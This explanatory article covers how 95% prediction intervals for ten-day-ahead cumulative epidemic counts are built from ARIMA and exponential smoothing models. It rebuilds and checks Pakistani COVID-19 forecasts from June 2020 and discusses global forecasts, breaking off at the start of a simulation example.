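# Prediction intervals for ten-day-ahead forecasts of cumulative epidemic counts: how they are built and how often they hold

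## Cumulative counts, forecast horizons and what a 95% interval promises

A prediction interval is a range that has a stated probability of containing a future observation. Epidemic forecasters publish these intervals alongside their single best guesses for running totals of cases, deaths and recoveries, often ten days ahead. For example, *Forecasting COVID-19 in Pakistan* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2020) used the country's figures up to 24 June 2020 to forecast 231,239 confirmed cases by 4 July, with a 95% prediction interval from 219,648 to 242,832.

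The target there is the cumulative count, the number of cases reported since the outbreak began. The forecast origin is 24 June, the last day of data. The horizon, h, is the number of days from the origin to the target day, here ten. The daily count is the number of cases newly reported in one day, which equals the change in the cumulative count from the day before.

### Ten days of errors in one number

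A total ten days ahead is today's total plus ten daily counts. Writing C for the cumulative count, y for the daily count and T for the origin:

$$C_{T+10} = C_T + y_{T+1} + y_{T+2} + \dots + y_{T+10}$$

Leaving aside later corrections, the forecaster already knows today's total, so all of the error comes from the next ten daily counts. The error on the total is the sum of the daily errors, and its size depends on how much they cancel. Suppose each day's error has a standard deviation of 100 cases. If the ten errors are independent, some highs offset some lows, and the error on the total has a standard deviation of 100 × √10, or about 316. If the forecaster has misjudged the level of the whole epidemic, so that every day is off by the same amount in the same direction, the standard deviation is 1,000. Epidemic forecasts probably tend toward the second case, because extra infections this week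 cause more infections next week. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, advise looking at each horizon separately because errors build up in cumulative forecasts, and the longest horizons can dominate an average score.

A true cumulative total cannot fall, although published totals occasionally do when a ministry removes duplicates. Intervals calculated in the usual way can still reach below today's figure. Suppose an outbreak is nearly over, with 50,000 cases so far, 300 more expected in the next ten days, and a margin of 600 either way. The interval runs from 49,700 to 50,900, and the quarter of it below 50,000 is impossible. Modelling the logarithm of the daily count helps because no day can then subtract cases, whereas taking the logarithm of the total only keeps the total above zero. Sensible lopsided intervals do appear in the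 literature. *Forecasting daily new infections, deaths and recovery cases due to COVID-19* gives a 95% interval of 0 to 2,536 for a forecast of 578 daily recoveries in Pakistan.

Percentage errors also look smaller on cumulative counts than on new cases, because the total includes cases already known when the forecast was made. Suppose an outbreak stands at 100,000 cases, a forecaster expects 12,000 more in ten days, and 10,000 arrive. The forecast of new cases was 20% too high, but the forecast total of 112,000 was only 1.8% above the actual 110,000. Had the outbreak stood at a million cases, the same error of 2,000 cases would have been 0.2% of the total. In March 2020, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, forecast a world total of 112 thousand confirmed cases, and the outcome was almost 127 thousand. They reported an error of 12.1%, but about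 88 thousand of those cases were already known when they made the forecast, and the error on new cases alone was about 40%.

Intervals also look narrower when their width is given as a percentage of the cumulative total. The Pakistani interval extends about 5% either side of the forecast total, but 30% either side of the roughly 38,000 new cases that the forecast implied. Checking whether an interval contains the outcome is a fairer test, because subtracting today's total from the outcome and both limits doesn't change the result.

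### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

Epidemic papers often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as an average or a growth rate, while a prediction interval is a range for a future observation. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, points out that the two involve different kinds of probability statement, because a future value is itself random when the forecast is made.

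A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. If 100 days of steady, independent daily counts have an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 961 to 1,039, and the 95% prediction interval for the next day's count runs from 606 to 1,394. Another thousand days of data would shrink the confidence interval to about 12 cases either side of the average but would hardly change the prediction interval, because counts would still vary as much from day to day. Anyone who used 961 to 1,039 as a range for the next day's count would be right on roughly one day in six.

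A Chilean paper, *Which curve provides the best explanation of the growth in confirmed COVID-19 cases*, uses "prediction interval" in the key to a figure but "confidence interval" in the text on the forecasts. *Using the kalman filter with Arima for the COVID-19 pandemic dataset of Pakistan* gives "95% confidence intervals" for forecasts of totals. This may just be loose labelling. Chatfield notes that a well-known 1986 textbook also used "confidence interval" for forecast ranges, so a reader has to check how an interval was calculated rather than rely on its name.

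Ali and colleagues correctly call their range a prediction interval but misinterpret it. They say it means that their point forecast lies within the range and that the upper limit is the maximum number of cases. The point forecast is in the middle by construction, so its position there is uninformative. The upper limit is not a maximum, because the count has a 2.5% chance of exceeding it if the model is right.

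Ideally, a prediction interval would account for everything that could make the forecast wrong. The statistics blog post *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) lists five sources of error and says that standard time series intervals typically account for only one, the random error in individual observations. This leaves out even uncertainty about the model's parameters, which ordinary regression intervals usually include.

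### The formula and its assumptions

Most published intervals have the same form:

$$\hat{C}_{T+h} \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma_h$$

The first term is the point forecast for h days after the origin, and σₕ is the standard deviation of forecast errors at that horizon. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For an 80% interval, the multiplier is 1.28.

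The main difficulty is estimating σ, the standard deviation of the forecast error. *Prediction intervals*, an online textbook section, gives a ten-step example from the stock market. The Dow Jones index stands at 3,830, the forecast for every later day is also 3,830, and one-day errors have a standard deviation of 22. The 95% interval is 3,787 to 3,873 for the next day and 3,694 to 3,966 for the tenth. The second interval is √10 times as wide because ten independent daily movements have accumulated. The interval for a cumulative case count usually widens faster because the daily counts added to it are also drifting.

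The formula assumes that errors are normal, that forecasts are right on average, and that the forecaster knows σ. Any of these assumptions can fail. A 95% interval contains the outcome about 83% of the time if forecasts run one standard deviation too high, and about 67% of the time if the true σ is twice the forecaster's estimate.

Averaging pulls the distribution of an estimated mean towards the normal, which gives a confidence interval for an average some protection against non-normal data. A prediction interval concerns a single observation and has no such protection, which is why the University of Texas' *Using Statistics* notes describe prediction as the less robust of the two. Chatfield's compromise is to keep the formula but publish 90% or 80% intervals, which depend less on the extreme tails. He thinks the uncertainty from estimating parameters is usually minor, though it could matter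 with fewer than about 50 observations. Forecasters have fewer than that in the first weeks of an epidemic.

### Hits, misses and coverage

An interval's nominal coverage is its stated probability of containing the outcome, such as 95%. Its empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside such intervals. Forecasts are calibrated when the two are close. *Quantifying the impact of hospital catchment area definitions on hospital admissions forecasts*, a study of COVID-19 in England, assesses calibration at each horizon by pooling forecasts from 15 dates for 138 hospital trusts.

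A single forecast interval either contains the outcome or misses it, so its empirical coverage is either 100% or zero. Whether 95% intervals are well calibrated can therefore be judged only over many forecasts. A forecast may not be useful even if its interval contains the outcome. In their first round, Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast 209 thousand cases, with a 90% interval from about 38 to 534 thousand. The outcome was just under 43 thousand, which fell within the interval even though the point forecast was 388% too high.

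Coverage is hard to judge from a small number of forecasts. If outcomes are independent, intervals that cover 80% of outcomes will still contain all of ten outcomes about 11% of the time, and perfect 95% intervals will miss at least one of twenty about 64% of the time.

The ten days of one forecast are not independent trials. Each day's cumulative total includes the previous day's, so a total outside the interval on day five will probably still be outside on day six. *GrowthPredict*, a software toolbox for fitting epidemic curves, computes coverage as the fraction of days on which the data fall inside the interval, which is a fair description of a single forecast. Rolling-origin evaluation gives better evidence of how often the intervals hold. The forecaster repeats the forecast from successive start dates and scores each one against later data. Even then, forecasts that start a day apart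 are scored against mostly the same days.

Coverage can also be too high. In one set of influenza forecasts that Bracher and colleagues examined, 80% intervals from two models contained 88% and 100% of outcomes. A forecaster could achieve perfect coverage by publishing very wide intervals. The interval score, for which lower is better, discourages this by adding the interval's width to a penalty proportional to the size of any miss. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 points for every case by which the outcome falls outside the interval. An interval 4,000 cases wide that misses by 100 therefore scores 8,000, the same as an interval 8,000 cases wide that contains the outcome.

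### Stationarity, differencing and breaks

To estimate how wrong a forecast might be, a model needs something in the past that resembles the future. Statisticians call a series stationary when its statistical properties do not depend on when someone observes it. A cumulative count is about as far from this as a series can be, because it only climbs. Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the value before, can often get closer. Here is an invented outbreak:

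| Day | Cumulative count | Daily count (first difference) | Change in daily count (second difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | |
| 3 | 122 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 135 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 147 | 12 | −1 |
| 6 | 160 | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 220 | 60 | 47 |
| 8 | 281 | 61 | 1 |
| 9 | 343 | 62 | 1 |

Up to day 6 the total climbs steadily, the daily count varies between 10 and 13, and the second differences stay near zero. The daily count might look stationary over a few days, but it won't over a whole epidemic, because it may drift up for weeks and then down, with no fixed level to which it returns. A level or slope that drifts at random like this is a stochastic trend, and a further difference can remove it. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says that two rounds of differencing are almost always enough and warns against using more than the data need,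 because unnecessary differencing creates patterns that weren't in the data.

Differencing does not remove exponential growth. If the total doubles daily, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, the differences are 100, 200 and 400, which also double. Taking logarithms first turns constant percentage growth into equal steps, so the differences are constant.

The table has a structural break at day 7, a lasting change in the process or its reporting that no one could foresee from past data. Perhaps the laboratories started counting a new category of patient, as happened in China's Hubei province in February 2020. A forecaster at day 6 who expected 13 cases a day would predict 199 for day 9, but the outcome is 343. No second difference up to then had been larger than 2, so an interval built from those numbers would be far too narrow. Differencing offers no protection before the break appears in the data.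 After that, it confines the break to a single spike of 47, and the model can carry on from the new level. Chatfield writes that after a sudden change in the underlying structure, no method of computing forecasts or intervals is likely to succeed.

### ARIMA and exponential smoothing

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. ARIMA models suit series that behave "as though they had no fixed mean", as O'Reilly's *Linear Nonstationary Models* puts it. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model differences the series d times, then predicts the result from its own p most recent values and the q most recent innovations. An innovation is the part of a day's observation that the model could not predict from earlier days. An ARIMA(0,2,1) model of a cumulative count differences the series twice and predicts the next change in the daily count from a fraction of the latest innovation. Beyond the first day,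 no innovations are available yet, so the model forecasts a constant daily count and the forecast total follows a straight line. OTexts notes that the interval widens faster with the horizon when d is higher.

Exponential smoothing (ETS, for error, trend and seasonal) starts from a weighted average in which the weights shrink as observations age. With a smoothing parameter of 0.5, the latest observation gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, then an eighth. Holt's version, from 1957, updates a level and a trend after each observation, and its forecast h days ahead is the last level plus h times the last trend. These methods gave only point forecasts for decades, until a statistical framework for prediction intervals was developed, with key papers in 1997 and 2002 (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, 2008). Holt's method with additive errors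 is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,2,2) model, so on a cumulative count it behaves much like the ARIMA example above. Exponential smoothing can also use a multiplicative trend, in which the total grows by a percentage each day instead of by a number of cases, and that version has no ARIMA equivalent.

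## Pakistan, June 2020: an ARIMA interval rebuilt and checked

Ali and colleagues forecast Pakistan's cumulative confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths for 4 July 2020. Of the three 95% prediction intervals, only the one for cases contained the outcome. Their data covered 120 days, from 26 February to 24 June. They fitted separate ARIMA(0,2,1) models to recoveries and deaths, and for cases they used a seasonal version that also accounts for the day of the week.

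The paper doesn't show how the software turned these models into intervals, but it includes enough estimates to redo the calculation. The figures below are recalculated from those estimates and Pakistan's official totals, and do not appear in the paper.

Ali and colleagues modelled cumulative counts because they found the daily figures irregular and thought the cumulative curves "more stable". The choice matters less than it seems to, because an ARIMA(0,2,1) model differences the cumulative count twice and so models changes in the daily count, which are still irregular.

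### From one day's surprise to a ten-day interval

Write y for the daily count, as before, and e for the innovation. An ARIMA(0,2,1) model of the total then amounts to a rule for the daily count:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$$

In the model, today's count equals yesterday's count, plus today's innovation (the actual count minus the forecast), plus θ times yesterday's innovation. Ali and colleagues estimate θ, the moving-average coefficient, at −0.5814 for deaths. If one day brings 50 more deaths than forecast, 58% of that excess disappears from the daily count the next day, and the other 42%, about 21 deaths a day, remains permanently.

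If the surprise comes on the first day after the forecast origin, the cumulative count is 50 higher than forecast on day one, 71 higher on day two and 92 higher on day three. By day ten it is about 238 higher, because nine daily increases of 21 have been added to the original 50.

In general, an innovation that arrives j days before the target day changes the total by 1 + j(1+θ) times its own size. The error of a forecast h days ahead is the sum of these effects:

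$$C_{T+h} - \hat{C}_{T+h} = \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \left[1 + j(1+\theta)\right] e_{T+h-j}$$

Statisticians call the multipliers psi weights. Gu (2024), in the lecture notes *STAT 520 Forecasting*, calculates them for a twice-differenced series. Once the moving-average terms run out, each weight is twice the previous one minus the one before that, so the weights follow a straight line, as they do in the formula here.

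Nobody knows the future innovations, but if they are independent and share one variance, σ², their contributions to the variance of the error simply add up:

$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \left[1 + j(1+\theta)\right]^2$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the point forecast. At ten days the sum is 10 + 90(1+θ) + 285(1+θ)². For deaths it equals 97.6, so the standard deviation of the ten-day error is √97.6 ≈ 9.88 times that of a single innovation.

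Depending on θ, two models with the same one-day error can have ten-day intervals that differ in width by a factor of six. If θ is −1, every surprise disappears from the daily count the next day, all ten weights equal 1, and the multiplier is √10, or 3.16, as in the stock market example earlier. If θ is 0, every surprise stays in the daily count permanently, the weights run from 1 to 10, and the multiplier is 19.6.

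Early shocks contribute most to the ten-day forecast error because their effects accumulate over more days. In the deaths model, shocks from the first three days account for 58% of the error's variance, while the tenth day's shock accounts for 1%.

### Rebuilding the published widths

The formula still needs a value for σ. Ali and colleagues report each model's root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of its one-day errors on the data they fitted it to, and this can stand in for σ. For deaths the RMSE is 12.87:

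$$1.96 \times 12.87 \times 9.88 \approx 249$$

The published interval extends 252 on either side of the forecast. For recoveries, θ is −0.8189 and the RMSE is 890.30, which gives a half-width of 10,418, compared with the published 10,552.

The cases model is harder to rebuild, partly because the paper probably omits a minus sign from its θ. Ali and colleagues print +0.3636, which would make the half-width about 21,500, nearly twice the published 11,592. A θ of −0.3636 gives 11,396, and the coefficients in the other two models are also negative.

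The cases model also has a weekly coefficient of 0.2305, which means 23% of each change in the daily count recurs a week later. An innovation seven or more days before the target day therefore has a second, smaller effect, which raises the three largest weights from 5.45, 6.09 and 6.73 to 5.69, 6.47 and 7.25.

| Series | θ | RMSE | Ten-day multiplier | Rebuilt half-width | Published half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
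| Cases | −0.3636 | 413.90 | 14.05 | 11,396 | 11,592 |
| Recoveries | −0.8189 | 890.30 | 5.97 | 10,418 | 10,552 |
| Deaths | −0.5814 | 12.87 | 9.88 | 249 | 252 |

The rebuilt widths are all between 1% and 2% too small, probably because the RMSE divides the sum of squared errors by all 120 days, whereas forecasting software usually divides by a smaller number to allow for differencing and estimating coefficients. Dividing by 117 for deaths and recoveries, and by 116 for cases, brings every half-width to within two of the published figure.

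The match shows that the published intervals allow only for future innovations of the same average size as past ones. They leave out any error in θ or in the choice of model. The textbook section *8.8 Forecasting* gives this omission as a reason ARIMA intervals tend to be too narrow.

The same formula gives the half-width at shorter horizons:

| Days ahead | Cases | Recoveries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
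| 1 | 811 | 1,745 | 25 |
| 2 | 1,556 | 2,701 | 44 |
| 5 | 4,434 | 5,408 | 109 |
| 10 | 11,396 | 10,418 | 249 |

One day ahead, the interval for recoveries is more than twice as wide as the one for cases. By day ten, the interval for cases is wider, because more of each unexpected change in the daily count carries over into later days. Both intervals keep widening as the forecast extends further. According to lecture notes from Florida State University, this happens with models that need differencing, while intervals from a stationary model settle at a limiting width. Extending the deaths forecast from 10 days to 20 would make its interval about 2.5 times as wide.

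### The forecasts against the official totals

Ali and colleagues' forecasts for 4 July should be scored against the totals announced on 5 July, because their paper dates each total one day before its announcement. Pakistan's government announced totals each morning for the 24 hours just ended, so a figure announced on 5 July mostly describes 4 July. The paper's last row of data, dated 24 June, has 192,970 cases and 81,307 recoveries. Newsweek Pakistan's *Nationwide testing drops below 22,000, raising questions about government’s ‘TTQ’ strategy* reports those as the totals at 9 a.m. on 25 June. 24 News HD's *Pakistan has 188,926 Covid-19 cases and 3,755 deaths* (2020) reports that the announcement on the morning of 24 June had put cases at only 188,926.

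Those totals come from *129,830 COVID-19 patients recovered so far*, a report by the state news agency, APP. The last column of the table below shows each error divided by the standard deviation implied by the published interval, which is the interval's half-width divided by 1.96.

| Series | Forecast | 95% interval | Outcome | Error (outcome minus forecast) | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
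| Cases | 231,239 | 219,648 to 242,832 | 228,474 | −2,765 | −0.5 |
| Recoveries | 111,616 | 101,063 to 122,168 | 129,830 | +18,214 | +3.4 |
| Deaths | 5,043 | 4,791 to 5,295 | 4,712 | −331 | −2.6 |

One of the three intervals contained the reported total. The totals announced on 4 July give the same result, with cases 1.0 standard deviation below the forecast, recoveries 2.5 above and deaths 3.3 below.

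If the model and its assumption of normal errors were correct, an error as large as the one for deaths would occur about once in 100 forecasts, and one as large as the one for recoveries about once in 1,400. If three 95% intervals were well calibrated and independent, two or more of them would miss less than 1% of the time. However, the three series come from one epidemic and share one forecast origin, so they provide less evidence than three separate forecasts would.

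The intervals are easier to judge as daily averages. The interval for cases ran from 2,668 to 4,986 new cases a day, and the actual average, 3,550, fell inside it. The interval for recoveries ran from 1,976 to 4,086 a day, and the actual average, 4,852, was above it. The interval for deaths ran from 89 to 139 a day, and the actual average, 81, was below it.

Steady testing probably helped the case forecast. Pakistan ran 21,835 tests on the last day of the data and averaged about 22,600 a day over the next ten days. A sharp rise in testing could have pushed confirmed cases well above the forecast without any change in the epidemic.

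Ali and colleagues also used their forecasts to estimate active cases, meaning confirmed cases minus recoveries and deaths. They put the number at 114,580 "with a maximum of 1,15,369" (115,369), only 789 higher. They calculated that maximum by subtracting the upper limits for recoveries and deaths from the upper limit for cases. This is a mistake, because active cases are highest when recoveries and deaths are low. Combining the upper limit for cases with the lower limits for recoveries and deaths gives 136,978. If the three errors were independent, a 95% interval would run from roughly 98,900 to 130,300. The actual number was 93,932.

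The paper came out on 30 November 2020, almost five months after the target date, but did not compare its forecasts with the outcomes. Ali and colleagues may have submitted it much earlier. They cautioned that lockdowns and other government action could change the figures, but they stressed the risk that cases would exceed the forecast if restrictions stayed loose. The actual count was slightly below the forecast.

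### Recoveries: a new definition

The forecast of recoveries stayed close to the official count until two days before the target. It implied about 3,031 recoveries a day, which would have brought the total announced on 2 July to about 102,500. The official total that morning was 104,694 (ARY News, *78 die, 4,339 more test positive for coronavirus in Pakistan*, 2020).

On 3 July, Pakistan's total recoveries jumped to 113,623, just inside the upper limit of the rebuilt interval for that day. On 4 July the total reached 125,094, about 7,000 above the limit. Recoveries had risen by 20,400 in two days, compared with a forecast rise of about 6,100.

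Newsweek Pakistan's *Nationwide active cases have reduced to 95,570* explains the jump. Until that week, officials counted a patient as recovered only after two consecutive negative tests. Under new guidelines, they automatically counted anyone who had three consecutive days without symptoms after ten days of infection. Punjab province alone reported 9,068 recoveries in the 4 July figures. The day before, it had reported more than 5,000, mainly people who had finished isolating at home, according to the news site ProPakistani.

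The change cleared a backlog and raised the daily count only briefly. By 6 July the country was reporting 1,819 recoveries a day, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Nationwide, 50 deaths were recorded in past 24 hours*. If the two unusual days had matched the forecast rate, the final total would have been about 115,500, well inside the interval. Nobody could have predicted from the recovery totals up to 24 June that the definition would change the following week.

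The data contained one sign that recoveries could arrive in batches. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan sees record Covid recoveries in a day* (2020) gives the previous daily record as 9,809 recoveries on 12 June, twelve days before the forecast origin. That day probably accounts for most of the model's RMSE. An RMSE of 890.30 over 120 days means the squared errors total about 95 million. If the model forecast around 1,500 recoveries for 12 June, the error was about 8,300 and its square about 69 million, over 70% of the total.

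Without that day, the interval might have been only half as wide. Its width came largely from averaging one huge batch with 119 much quieter days. A normal distribution fits such a series poorly because it overestimates how often moderate surprises occur and greatly underestimates how often very large ones do.

### Deaths: the weight of one day

Deaths slowed during the forecast period, averaging 81 a day instead of the 114 the forecast implied. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan's coronavirus cases fall for fifth consecutive day* reports a record 153 deaths on 19 June, and by 6 July the daily count was down to 50. New cases had peaked earlier, at 6,825 on 13 June, according to Hussain (2020), a wire report from Islamabad. Deaths usually follow cases by a couple of weeks, so a forecaster looking at both series might have expected deaths to fall. An ARIMA model fitted only to deaths does not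 use the case counts.

The slowdown explains only part of the miss, because much of it comes from a single day's figure. Pakistan announced 60 deaths on 24 June, 148 on 25 June and 59 on 26 June. The 25 June figure was the last one Ali and colleagues used. Punjab reported 86 of the 148 deaths, compared with 13 to 35 a day from 2 to 6 July. The one-day jump looks more like uneven reporting than a change in the epidemic, although the news reports don't explain it.

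The printed coefficient makes it possible to work out how the 148 affected the forecast. The forecast for every later day equals the last daily count plus θ times the last innovation. Since that forecast was 114, the innovation must have been about 59:

$$148 - 0.5814 \times 59 \approx 114$$

Before the last figure arrived, the same model implied about 89 deaths a day (148 minus 59). With θ fixed, a forecast made one day earlier would have put the final total at about 4,735, close to the actual 4,712.

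Pakistan reported 59 deaths on the first day after the forecast origin, 55 fewer than forecast. An innovation on the first day has a weight of 4.77 in the ten-day total, so this shortfall accounts for about 262 of the final error of 331. A forecast made one day later with the same θ and σ would have been about 4,780, with an interval from roughly 4,560 to 5,000 that contained the outcome.

Prediction intervals made the day before and the day after would both have contained the actual count, but the one Ali and colleagues published did not. This is a good reason not to judge a method by one forecast origin. It also suggests that the model reacted too strongly to noisy daily figures. If deaths missing from one day's report are added to the next, a high count is weak evidence about the trend, and a θ closer to −1 would suit the data better.

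### One variance for the whole outbreak

A more general fault is that the interval assumed much smaller daily errors than the last few deaths figures imply. The same calculation for one day earlier gives an innovation of about −50 for the announcement of 24 June. The innovations on three successive days were therefore about −50, +59 and −55, but the interval assumed a standard deviation of 12.87. If innovations were normally distributed with that standard deviation, one as large as +59 would occur less than once in 100,000 days.

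The figure of 12.87 is so low because it averages over the whole outbreak. In the early weeks Pakistan reported few or no deaths, so the model could hardly be off by more than a few deaths. The last two days make up under 2% of the period but account for about 30% of the total squared error.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose innovations have a standard deviation of 3 for the first 60 days of an outbreak and 18 for the next 60. The RMSE over the whole period is:

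$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 18^2}{2}} \approx 12.9$$

An interval that uses 12.9 should be about 40% wider for the days ahead. Once an epidemic has faded, the same averaging makes intervals too wide, because the RMSE still includes the errors from the peak.

The published deaths interval would have contained the outcome if σ had been about 17 instead of 13. Recent errors suggest an even larger σ, but it is hard to say how much larger. With a σ of 50, roughly the size of the last few errors, the ten-day interval would have extended about 970 either side of the forecast. That would have ruled out very little, since the forecast implied only 1,139 new deaths. Estimating σ from the last two or three weeks would be a reasonable compromise, though the estimate would be noisy. Modelling the logarithm of the daily count would also help, because percentage errors tend to stay more stable as counts grow.

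Ali and colleagues mention a model designed for this problem, autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity (ARCH), in which the variance of the innovations changes over time. They recommend it for future work on data with a nonlinear trend. A better reason to use it would have been changing variance, which was already present in their own data.

### Choosing a model by its fit

Ali and colleagues compared eleven methods for each series and chose the one with the lowest RMSE and mean absolute error. They concluded that ARIMA models forecast more accurately than the others. But they calculated both measures on the data they had used to fit the models, so the comparison shows only which method fit those data best.

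The differences between the leading methods were also tiny:

| Series | ARIMA | Holt's linear trend | ETS with additive trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 413.90 | 422.97 | 422.97 |
| Recoveries | 890.30 | 890.40 | 890.45 |
| Deaths | 12.87 | 12.95 | 12.88 |

For deaths, ARIMA beat exponential smoothing by only a hundredth of a death per day. A small difference is expected because ARIMA(0,2,1) is almost the same model as Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing. For cases, the lead was 2%, but that ARIMA model had an extra weekly coefficient, and extra coefficients generally improve the fit to past data whether or not they improve forecasts. Some of the other methods were never plausible. One forecast the cumulative count with its historical average, which makes little sense for a total that only rises, and its RMSE for cases was 53,559.

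The mean absolute error of 29.20 given for ARIMA's recovery forecasts is probably a misprint for about 292. Exponential smoothing has 294.40, and two models with almost identical RMSEs are very unlikely to differ tenfold in mean absolute error. Another method has exactly the same pair of errors, 1,096.68 and 511.64, for both recoveries and deaths, which must be a copying mistake in at least one of the tables.

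A low one-day error doesn't guarantee a low ten-day error either. A model that follows every movement in the daily count can do well one day ahead but project a passing movement ten days into the future. The deaths forecast did something similar with the figure of 148.

A hold-out test would have addressed both problems. Ali and colleagues could have fitted the models to data up to 14 June, forecast the totals for 24 June and compared them with the figures they already had. Repeating this with the data ending on each day from 15 May to 14 June would have produced 31 ten-day errors for each series. The forecast periods would have overlapped heavily, but the errors would have shown how far ten-day forecasts missed and whether 95% intervals contained about 95% of outcomes. Chatfield gives the gap between how well a model fits past data and how accurately it forecasts as one reason prediction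 intervals tend to be too narrow.

*Forecasting COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Using Empirical Data Analysis in Korea* found that the ARIMA model that fits best is not always the one that predicts best. It divided January to October 2020 into five periods, based on the peaks and lulls of the first waves, and ranked models by both fit and prediction error. The most accurate predictions came from a model of five-day averages, which smooth out some of the day-to-day noise that caused trouble in Pakistan.

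### A later check in Kuwait

Alabdulrazzaq, Alenezi and colleagues (2021) compared their intervals with the outcomes after the whole forecast period had passed. In *On the accuracy of ARIMA based prediction of COVID-19 spread*, they forecast confirmed and recovered cases in Kuwait through the phases of the government's plan for controlling the virus. They report that the actual values were well within the model's 95% bounds for most of the period, even though the government kept revising its measures. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.996, and they call the accuracy "appropriate and satisfactory".

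This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, and it is more favourable to ARIMA than the Pakistani results. But "most of the time" is a weak standard for a 95% interval, because it could mean 60% of days or 99%, and a calibrated method should cover about 95%. The days also all come from one country's epidemic, so a long run of counts inside the interval may reflect a single good forecast of the trend.

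The correlation adds very little, because it measures whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together and would still be a perfect 1 if every forecast were exactly twice the outcome. Across the first day and the last five days of the forecast period, the Pakistani deaths forecast has a correlation above 0.999 with the official totals, yet the total was outside the rebuilt 95% interval on all six days.

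## Global COVID-19 counts, February to May 2020: intervals from exponential smoothing

On cumulative counts, the usual form of exponential smoothing gives nearly the same prediction intervals as the ARIMA models for Pakistan. A less common form, in which the total grows by a percentage each day, gives much wider intervals. From February to May 2020, Petropoulos and Makridakis used this form to forecast the world's confirmed COVID-19 cases ten days ahead, posting their forecasts on Twitter as they went. The outcome fell inside their 50% interval in 11 of the 12 rounds, although a 50% interval should contain the outcome only about half the time.

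### Holt's method as a statistical model

Adding a random error to Holt's method turns it into a statistical model, which forecasters label ETS(A,A,N) for additive error, additive trend and no seasonal pattern. With ℓ for the level, b for the trend and e for the innovation, its equations for a cumulative count are:

$$C_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + e_t$$

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$$

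$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

The smoothing parameters α and β are the fractions of each innovation added to the level and the trend. If α is 0.8, β is 0.3 and today's total is 100 cases above the forecast, the new level is 80 cases higher than expected and the trend rises by 30 cases a day.

An innovation that arrives j days before the target day changes the final total by α + βj times its own size, except that the last day's innovation counts in full. Adding up the squares gives the variance of the h-day error, as in *Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a chapter of the 2008 book by Hyndman and colleagues:

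$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2\left[1 + (h-1)\left(\alpha^2 + \alpha\beta h + \frac{\beta^2 h(2h-1)}{6}\right)\right]$$

If β is zero, the trend never changes and the variance grows linearly with the horizon. If β is above zero, the variance grows with the cube of the horizon in the long run, so doubling the horizon can make the interval up to 2.8 times as wide.

The ARIMA(0,2,1) model is the special case in which α equals 1. The level is then always the latest total, and each daily count is the previous day's trend plus an innovation. Subtracting one daily count from the next leaves:

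$$y_t - y_{t-1} = e_t + (\beta - 1)e_{t-1}$$

This is the ARIMA rule with θ = β − 1. For the Pakistani deaths model, θ was −0.5814, so β is 0.4186. With α = 1 and h = 10, the variance formula gives 97.6σ², the same as the ARIMA calculation.

Software can choose a value of α other than 1, but there is little reason to do so for cumulative counts. Unless officials revise the figures, every case in today's total is also in tomorrow's, so the level should be adjusted by the full forecast error.

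### Percentage growth and percentage errors

Petropoulos and Makridakis wanted a model that could follow exponential growth. They chose ETS(M,M,N), in which both the error and the trend are multiplicative:

$$C_t = \ell_{t-1} b_{t-1}(1 + \varepsilon_t)$$

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} b_{t-1}(1 + \alpha\varepsilon_t)$$

$$b_t = b_{t-1}(1 + \beta\varepsilon_t)$$

Here b is a growth factor, so 1.05 means growth of 5% a day. The innovation ε is a proportion of the forecast, so 0.02 means that the total was 2% above the forecast.

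They chose the multiplicative trend by judgement. An additive trend sometimes did better on information criteria, which weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but they thought it better to err on the high side. Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou (2020) write in *COVID-19*, the longer paper that covers all 12 rounds, that most software leaves out multiplicative trends by default because the forecasts can grow explosively.

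Petropoulos and colleagues made a separate decision to use multiplicative errors. They knew these would generally produce wider intervals and preferred to overstate the uncertainty. The choice affects only the intervals, because additive and multiplicative errors give identical point forecasts if the smoothing parameters are the same (OTexts, *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*).

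Following the equations forward from the forecast origin gives the total h days later:

$$C_{T+h} = \ell_T\, b_T^{\,h}\,(1+\varepsilon_{T+h})\prod_{j=1}^{h-1}(1+\alpha\varepsilon_{T+h-j})(1+\beta\varepsilon_{T+h-j})^{j}$$

In a ten-day forecast, the first day's innovation changes the growth factor for all nine remaining days, so its effects multiply together. Unlike a sum of normal errors, this product is not normally distributed, and no simple formula gives its upper and lower limits. Even the exact variance would not give them, because the rule of 1.96 standard deviations either side assumes a normal distribution. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* has formulas for only half of the 30 exponential smoothing models and recommends simulation for ETS(M,M,N).

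### Simulating an interval

Simulation generates thousands of possible future paths instead of using the formula. Suppose an outbreak has reached 100,000 cases and is growing by 5% a day, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and an innovation standard deviation of 2%.

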